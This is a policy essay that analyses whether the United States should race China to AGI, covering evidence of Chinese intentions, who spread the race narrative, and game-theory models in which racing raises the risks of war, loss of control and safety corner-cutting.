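This was partly because the United States had few bombs at first and partly because it was unwilling to use them. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. That might have preserved the monopoly for a time, but the government was unwilling to kill so many Russians. The bomb was also poorly suited to securing political aims such as fair elections in Poland.

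Advocates of racing can fairly say that superintelligence would be different from the atomic bomb. AI could help design better AI, so a lead in AI might increase itself in a way that the American lead in atomic bombs did not. A superintelligence might also offer gentler means of control, such as disabling a rival's weapons without killing anyone, and a president would be more willing to use those than atomic bombs.

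Other differences make domination harder now. China already has nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked during the American monopoly. Stalin also needed uranium and enormous plants to build a bomb, while a spy can copy a model's weights like any other file. The American case is good evidence that a few years' monopoly does not lead to domination by itself. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that could disarm a nuclear power, because the atomic bomb could not do that.

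### A year ahead, and then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what the United States would do with a one-year lead. In the essay's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year before China and shows it to the world. China's leader, Xi Jinping, declares a national emergency, and China starts racing, now knowing that AGI is possible and having an American example to copy. For a year, the United States owns millions of AGIs and China has none.

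Gwern lists some things the United States could do if it built AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI projects, stopping just short of nuclear war, but China could rebuild them, so the sabotage would have to go on indefinitely without ever provoking a war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but China would veto the resolution. It could license its AGI to China, which might keep the peace but would give up the advantage it had raced for. Or it could have a year of economic growth above 10 percent before the Chinese systems arrived.

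In 2024, Amodei proposed winning adversaries over to a coalition of democracies by sharing AI's benefits, a more developed answer than most. The plan could work if China valued those benefits more than its independence and believed a stronger United States would keep its promises, but a year is very little time to establish either condition.

Aschenbrenner would use some of the lead to make the systems safe. That is a sensible use of a year, but it leaves open what happens afterward. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly might answer that the lead would keep growing. This answers Gwern only if Katzke and Futerman's first condition holds. And if China still had its nuclear weapons, the United States could face the same choices even with a ten-year lead.

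Gwern doesn't consider asking the AGIs for a plan a serious answer, since they may only recommend something people have already refused to do. They might think of something better, but a government can't base its policy on that hope. Gwern also asks who would decide, since a company executive might want to share AGI with China while the president wants to bomb China's data centres.

Of these options, only forcible prevention would preserve the monopoly without China's agreement. The United States would have to stop every Chinese project and watch for new ones for as long as the technology remained dangerous. To do that without risking nuclear retaliation, it would already need a decisive strategic advantage. Without one, it would have to decide whether to attack a country that can strike back, having declined to wage preventive war on the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

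### If the advantage is real, and if it isn't

Whether the winner would dominate therefore depends largely on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, it gravely endangers international security whoever wins. China would then have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, and the United States would likewise fear a Chinese project. Anyone who argues for racing because the winner would gain a decisive advantage must therefore count the danger created by that advantage among the risks.

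Even without such an advantage, coming second would hurt the United States. China might have a better chance of taking Taiwan, or American companies might lose markets, and either would justify real effort to stay ahead. But Fearon concludes that fear of another state getting AGI first gives less reason for costly or extreme policies than people suppose.

Most people will be unsure whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who puts the chance at only 5 percent might still want to race, because Chinese domination would be so bad. But the race would also be most dangerous in that 5 percent of cases, so the low probability reduces the expected benefit of racing without making it any safer.

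Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If Beijing wrongly believed that an American system was about to make China's nuclear missiles useless, it might attack the data centre.

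## Whether China is racing

The argument for racing assumes that another country is racing to AGI or soon will be, and its American advocates nearly always mean China. But Washington and Beijing could each misjudge the other. If China mainly wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals, an all-out American effort would bring all the dangers of a race even though there was no opponent to beat.

### What a race would look like from outside

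A government racing to AGI would probably name AGI as a goal, at least in the plans its own officials have to carry out. It would spend very large sums on frontier models, concentrate scarce chips in a few big projects, hide its best work from rivals, and drop safety rules that slowed it down. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, adds signs outsiders could watch for, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

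Any of this evidence can mislead. Governments announce goals they never fund, and a country may spend little on frontier models only because it can't get the chips. States also lie, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then, Belfield recounts, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AGI project would be harder to hide because it would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but a lack of visible evidence can't settle whether China is racing.

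### Plans, money and chips

China's published goals give little support to the idea of a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main national AI programme, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic problems. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This commitment is cautious, and it may be weaker still in Chinese, where the term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

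Officials also measure their success mostly by adoption. People's Daily's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that in November the state planning commission claimed that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, and promised to extend AI Plus through 2030. A month later the industry ministry announced that more than 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI in manufacturing. But 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* also reports that the ministry will concentrate on advanced chips and fundamental algorithms, and encourage research on brain-inspired AI. These priorities are consistent with pursuing AGI, but also with wanting better factories and fewer American chips.

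Chinese investment in AI is substantial but much smaller than American investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that openly pursue AGI, had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. These figures don't show what China would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for their restraint, they could abandon it once they have more of both.

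Transformer's strongest evidence against a state race is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a large national AGI project would require. A roadmap from November 2026 complicates this a little. The government plans to support clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips and build a national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). If officials could see where the country's chips were and how they were being used, they could commandeer them more easily. The stated purpose is more ordinary, however. *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) describes computing as one of six infrastructure networks in a wider programme that also covers water, electricity, urban pipelines and logistics. Beijing seems to be treating computing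 power as a utility, though it could still redirect it in an emergency.

Secrecy, another sign of racing, is mostly missing. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their best models, which would be strange if Beijing expected whoever had the best model to rule the world. There are some signs of tightening, however. *The three main doctrines* also cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, and by July 2026 the media were reporting that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's open models. Both measures might only be meant to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets.

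### Xi's speech and the safety rules

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, praised open source, and did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He said AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

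In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu is less sure that action will follow and notes that China still regulates applications much more than the underlying models.

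Her distinction matters because a rule about what a chatbot may tell the public does little to slow the training of the next model. A government that was racing could accept many such rules, especially ones that also serve censorship. China's safety policy would be much better evidence that it isn't racing if the government had delayed a major training run for safety. Xi also had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible, since he used the speech to promote a new Shanghai-based international AI organisation and offer developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes.

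Still, a leader bent on racing would not need to put loss of control on the agenda, and other Party writers have gone further since. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It can also support either reading of Chinese intentions, because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is possible may want to prevent it or to make sure it doesn't happen first in the United States.

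### Companies with larger ambitions

The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence, with AGI as a stage along the way. Alibaba had already planned the three-year investment of about $53 billion that Chan described to Congress, although that money also pays for ordinary cloud services. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's announcement suggests otherwise unless it was mostly marketing.

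Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. This is a fair criticism of citing Wu's announcement as proof that China is catching up. It is a weaker criticism of citing it as evidence that China is racing, because ambition is part of racing. A better objection is that Wu doesn't speak for the Chinese state. Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that adding computing power to language models will produce it, and thinks true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

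Anyone who insists on evidence of a state project should apply the same standard to the United States. Washington has no central AGI project either, and the American effort is mainly private companies competing with one another. If that counts as a race, then Alibaba and Zhipu could be running one in China with much less money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China's rise in AI as a broad national effort combining state-backed industrial policy with leading firms and a large scientific workforce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson likewise sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

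Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke argued the opposite in The Wire China in 2025. They found no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project, and reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect current methods to be enough for AGI. They wrote only that China was not "presently" racing. Rendall and colleagues similarly concluded in October 2026 that China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

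Judging by the public evidence, they are probably right about the Chinese government. The companies' ambitions are real, but the government's plans and its handling of chips don't yet look like an attempt to win a race to AGI. A secret project is possible, but a future one is more likely, because the government would only have to change its mind. It can move quickly and already has capable companies to work with.

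### Who spread the race story, and what they gained

Many people in Washington take a Chinese state race for granted, even though the evidence for one appears thin. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines why, tracing how technology companies used the story to promote their policies. One of the co-authors presents much of the material in Transformer, following the claim through newspaper adverts, congressional hearings, policy submissions, government contracts and political donations.

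The story took hold after China published its national AI plan in 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in federal money to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. His notes, which a news photographer captured and the AI Now Institute reproduces, included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

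Defence contractors made the same case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive talks of the need to "dominate", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

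More recently, companies have used China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft reports that the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, has said policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", along with milder remarks by Anthropic and Google about competition.

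Tracing the story this way shows who told it and what they received, but not what officials would have done without it. The Pentagon would probably have bought a good deal of AI anyway. The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic used it to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Not everyone who believed the story was selling something. Several Biden officials had worked on catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same concern, funded think tanks that shaped their policy. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

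Defenders of racing can reply that a self-interested claim may still be true. Arms manufacturers profited from warnings about Soviet missiles, but by the 1970s the Soviet Union did have many missiles. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim, and Chinese officials also have motives for denying that they are racing. Altman described a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project, but eight years later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could find no sign of one.

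### Szilárd, Ellsberg and the missing rivals

People with no financial stake can also be wrong about a race. The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what governments would do with it. German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and by 1939 Szilárd feared a German bomb more. That August, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941.

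According to Belfield, Hitler decided against an atomic bomb programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. When the Manhattan Project scientists achieved their first chain reaction that December, they didn't know Germany had dropped out, and most of their work was still ahead of them.

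By the autumn of 1944 at least one Los Alamos scientist, Joseph Rotblat, had heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason, although a reader of Belfield's essay points out that the others at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August. Szilárd and about 70 other scientists had petitioned for the bomb to be used only if Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman.

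Secrecy helped keep the project going, since Rotblat could not explain his departure to colleagues who might have followed him. The war with Japan also gave the bomb a new purpose, and by then thousands of people had spent years on the work and were close to success. Belfield thinks stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it, which should worry anyone who plans to race now and slow down if China turns out not to be racing.

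Daniel Ellsberg had a similar experience at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, in the late 1950s. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise Soviet missile attack. In 1961 an intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States continued its build-up even after the 1961 estimate.

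These stories are told with hindsight. In 1939 a German bomb was a reasonable fear, and so terrible a prospect that even a modest chance of it justified a great effort. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start. He also chose cases that suit his warning. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb, expecting it to take a decade when it took four years. History therefore gives no reason to assume that a feared rival is usually absent, but it does give governments a reason to keep checking and to share what they find with the people doing the work. American officials know much more about Chinese AI than Szilárd knew about German physics, because they can read Chinese plans and test Chinese models.

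### Could an American race start a Chinese one?

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. A Chinese official who reads that the United States wants "global dominance" in AI has to consider what the United States would do with it. Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, was at the 2025 World AI Conference when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

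Chip controls may have a similar effect. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to seek leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Building its own chips because it can't rely on American ones would leave China better equipped to race to AGI, though it wouldn't by itself mean that China was racing.

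Advocates of racing commonly answer that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would only give China a head start. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes this view without endorsing it. But in the four years since the first broad chip controls, and the more than one year since the Action Plan, Beijing's visible response has been domestic chips, open models and wider adoption. That counts against the view that China was always going to race, and so far it is also somewhat reassuring for Americans who worry about provoking a race.

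Beijing may not yet have decided whether to race. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. But American policymakers may have trouble responding to good news about China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, none had a clear answer. If Beijing did launch an AGI project, the Americans who had predicted one would feel vindicated, but it would be hard to tell whether they had foreseen it or helped to cause it.

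## Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

If Beijing hasn't decided whether to race, each government will choose partly by guessing what the other will do. Many advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which they think the guess hardly matters. In their view, the United States should race if China does, to avoid being dominated, and should also race if China doesn't, to gain an advantage. China would reason the same way, so both would race even if both would prefer that neither did. Critics see a trust dilemma, in which a country with good evidence of its rival's restraint would do better to hold back too.

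### The payoffs that make racing look unavoidable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the advocates' view with a table of invented payoffs, in which a higher number means a better outcome. With the United States and China as the players, and the American payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

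If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for China, so both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both stayed silent. A promise to hold back gives little assurance in such a game, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

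Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the advocates have the order wrong. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps of war.

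With those numbers, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (5 rather than 3) and to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each may settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both race. Both countries prefer the first.

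The last adjustment matters most, and someone who expects little from international cooperation would reject it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also subtract the risks of a race only when both countries race, though a lone racer could lose control of its AI too. If the table includes that danger whenever either country races, a trust dilemma can arise without any extra benefit from cooperation.

### Adding a catastrophe

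The risk figures in this example are purely illustrative and come from none of the published models. Start with the original payoffs of 3, 2, 4 and 0. Suppose one racer brings a 15 percent chance of a disaster that leaves each country with −C instead of its usual payoff, and two racers bring a 30 percent chance. A lone racer then has an 85 percent chance of getting 4 and a 15 percent chance of getting −C, which is worth 3.4 − 0.15C on average. The same calculation gives the other American payoffs:

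| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 | −0.15C |
| **US races** | 3.4 − 0.15C | 1.4 − 0.3C |

If China holds back, racing is better for the United States only if 3.4 − 0.15C is more than 3, which means C must be below about 2.7. If China races, racing is better only if 1.4 − 0.3C is more than −0.15C, which means C must be below about 9.3. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.7 and in a trust dilemma when it is between 2.7 and 9.3. Above that, each does best to hold back whatever the other does. One value from each range shows the difference:

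| C | Both hold back | US races alone | Both race | US holds back alone | Best American choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.25 | 1.1 | −0.15 | Race |
| 5 | 3 | 2.65 | −0.1 | −0.75 | Do what China does |
| 12 | 3 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −1.8 | Hold back |

On this scale, zero is the payoff for holding back while the rival races and wins. Someone who thinks losing to China would be as bad as the disaster would set C at zero and find that racing is always best. The physicist Arthur Compton held nearly the opposite view, which implies an enormous C. Katzke and Futerman recount that, when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

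In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. With these payoffs, the probability of Chinese restraint has to be above 1.4 − 0.15C, so the threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. It is 80 percent if C is 4, 65 percent if C is 5 and 20 percent if C is 8.

The thresholds are sensitive to the payoffs chosen, because once a table includes probabilities, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, a country would prefer it to mutual restraint until C reached 14. For values of C between 9.3 and 14, each country would then want to race if the other held back, and to hold back if the other raced. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't give way.

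The analysis also depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer doubles the risk. If China is already racing and an American race would add no danger, the United States does better to race too, however large C is, though the game can still be a trust dilemma. Anyone defending an American race as a response to China should therefore argue about how much risk the second racer adds, which matters more to that decision than the total risk of AI.

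### How competitors cut safety

A country in these tables either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a model in which each team chooses how careful to be. Every team has a level of ability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team that picks 1 can't cause a disaster, but it gives up the most speed.

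Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory between the two, depending on a parameter called enmity. At zero enmity a team doesn't care who wins, while at the maximum of 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, neither knows either team's ability, and dropping all precautions would make up for the largest possible difference in ability. The formulas then give a 50 percent chance of disaster. The chance rises to 80 percent with five teams, but falls to zero with two teams that have half as much enmity. The number of teams matters because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. A team with more competitors wins less often, so it expects less harm from cutting a precaution.

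Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams still at maximum enmity, but with ability counting for twice as much, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's ability. It is about 33 percent if each knows only its own and about 42 percent if both know everyone's, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This need not count against letting countries inspect each other's AI projects. The model concerns knowledge of ability, and an inspector could check whether a country was keeping to its precautions without revealing how good its researchers were.

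The model's most alarming results also depend on the teams' enmity, or how much they hate losing to each other. When two teams know nothing and the risk is 50 percent, both take full precautions if enmity is a half or less. In this model, an American official who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction therefore adds to the danger, whether or not he is right.

### How much confidence restraint needs

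Katzke and Futerman explain how a government could knowingly risk human survival. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate everyone else. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build the system because building carries the lower risk.

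But the same government would stop if it had evidence that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a trust dilemma. They argue that war, loss of control and damage to a country's own political system make even winning the race worse than mutual restraint. If so, neither country would want to cheat on an agreement that it expected the other to keep.

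Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 11 percent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the chance would have to be above 33 percent. Neither percentage is a real estimate, because both sets of payoffs mainly rank the outcomes. But they do support Katzke and Futerman's point that verification of an agreement needn't be perfect if both countries badly want to avoid a race.

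The writer Hunter Ash objects that AI doesn't allow the kind of deterrence that nuclear weapons do. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same as using it. If China secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the United States can't respond by starting its own project. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

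*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, replies with a formula. It sets the value of mutual restraint at zero, the value of winning at W and the harm of catastrophe at D. A country whose rival is holding back should also hold back if the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is Ash's 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent.

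The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose. A country whose rival is holding back isn't about to lose, so it only has to compare victory and its risks with the present situation. The fear of losing matters when the rival might be racing, and it raises how confident a country must be before holding back. Ash's point about secret projects is therefore still serious, but it is about detection and doesn't show that a country would want to race against a rival it knew was holding back.

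A reader of the post objects that winning could be worth more than the formula's examples suggest, because the winner might control the resources of the whole universe. The reader adds that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. I doubt many heads of government think this way, but some founders of AI companies might.

Researchers at RAND reach a similar conclusion by a different method. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare a country's expected gain from accelerating alone with the loss that acceleration causes both countries. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, and that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. The expected gain is then 2. If the shared loss is less than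 2, the countries are in the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If it is more, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. The model assumes that the loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does.

Governments revise their AI policies every year, and rivals who meet repeatedly can often cooperate by threatening to retaliate later. AGI would end the game, so Abraham and colleagues' model includes a chance that it arrives in each round. The temptation to accelerate, relative to the ordinary returns from AI, counts nine times as much when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 10 percent. If the model is right, the two countries would find it easier to agree on restraint while AGI still seemed some way off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General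 Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

### When one country is ahead

These tables all treat the two countries as equals, though the United States is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a follower. Its model has four variables: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. Each country either pauses, which removes all risk if it wins, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure with the help of expert surveys, whose answers vary widely.

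The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, both mutual racing and a mutual pause are stable. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it.

Their formulas show where each world begins. The table below assumes that the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. C is again the cost of catastrophe, but here a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. The gap is on a scale where racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.15.

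| Leader's gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that near-parity favours racing, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. This is right in the sense that mutual racing can persist up to a C of 8.9 between equals, but only up to 1.4 when the gap is 0.2. However, racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range when the gap is small than when there is no gap. The follower has the stronger reason to race, because it would probably lose if both countries paused.

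In the model, two countries that pause still develop superintelligence, but with perfect safety. The leader usually gets there first, so the follower can lose from a mutual pause. A real moratorium would leave the follower where it is today, which it would probably much prefer to losing a safe race. The model therefore seems to overstate how often a follower would reject a moratorium. It fits a slowdown better, because the leader would still expect to win.

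The model also suggests that a larger American lead, which some people want in order to have more time for caution, would make the United States more willing to slow down but China less willing, unless China has some share in the result. With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses however little harm a catastrophe would do, but the follower races unless that harm, C, is above 3.9. Reducing the winner's advantage makes both countries more willing to pause. If they are equally matched, a 30 percent reduction lowers the C needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because neither country can then be as sure that racing will bring victory.

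Several of the model's simplifications affect these numbers. It uses a single parameter for both the risk of racing and the speed gained, so it cannot represent a case where racing is very dangerous but only slightly faster. The risk also depends only on whether the winner raced, so a second racer adds little danger. When the two countries are equal and uncertainty is low, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 percent if one races, because its rival may still win safely, and 15 percent if both do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would change the risk. They also leave out a third choice, continuing to develop AI with more attention to safety, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

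### Whose payoffs, and whose fears?

Under these models, someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma has to believe both that losing would be terrible and that racing alone would be better than mutual restraint, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. The models can't show whether racing alone is better, because their authors choose the payoffs, and a small change in the payoffs can turn one game into another.

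Governments also act on the risks they perceive. In the worked example, suppose Beijing thinks C is 5 and Washington thinks it is 1. Washington then races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would rather that neither raced, but if it understands what Washington thinks, it races too, because its payoff is −0.1 if it races and −0.75 if it doesn't. One government that doubts the risk is therefore enough to start a race. Trump has dismissed the AI companies' fears as a hoax, so the payoffs as he sees them may form a prisoner's dilemma even if the true payoffs form a trust dilemma.

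Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They point to the thousands of people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have since founded. This is good evidence that officials worry more about catastrophe than they used to. But which dilemma they face depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, and American officials also seem to value winning more than they did in 2023.

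Treating the United States as one player is also a simplification. American AI development is mostly a competition among companies, and a company might ignore much of the harm a disaster would do to others. If the country's C is 5 but a company counts only 2 of it, with the other payoffs unchanged, the country is in a trust dilemma and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. The company would keep racing even if it were certain its rivals had stopped. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore do little unless each government could also restrain its own developers.

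Politicians also have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues note that a president who has to win an election every four years may prefer a policy that brings quick benefits to one that is better for the country over several decades. A president who slowed down American AI would have to defend the decision to voters long before anyone knew whether it had prevented a disaster.

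## How racing raises the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how badly it could go for the country that wins, and Katzke and Futerman think it could go very badly. They accept the advocates' premise of a decisive military advantage, and assume that governments understand it and put their own survival first. From these premises, they try to show that the advocates' position leads to a conclusion the advocates would reject.

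On these premises, the winner would have to finish the system before a nuclear-armed rival attacked the project, then keep control of it, and then stop the people in charge of it from taking over their own country. Even with an 80 percent chance of success at each step (an invented figure), the chance of succeeding at all three would be only about 51 percent.

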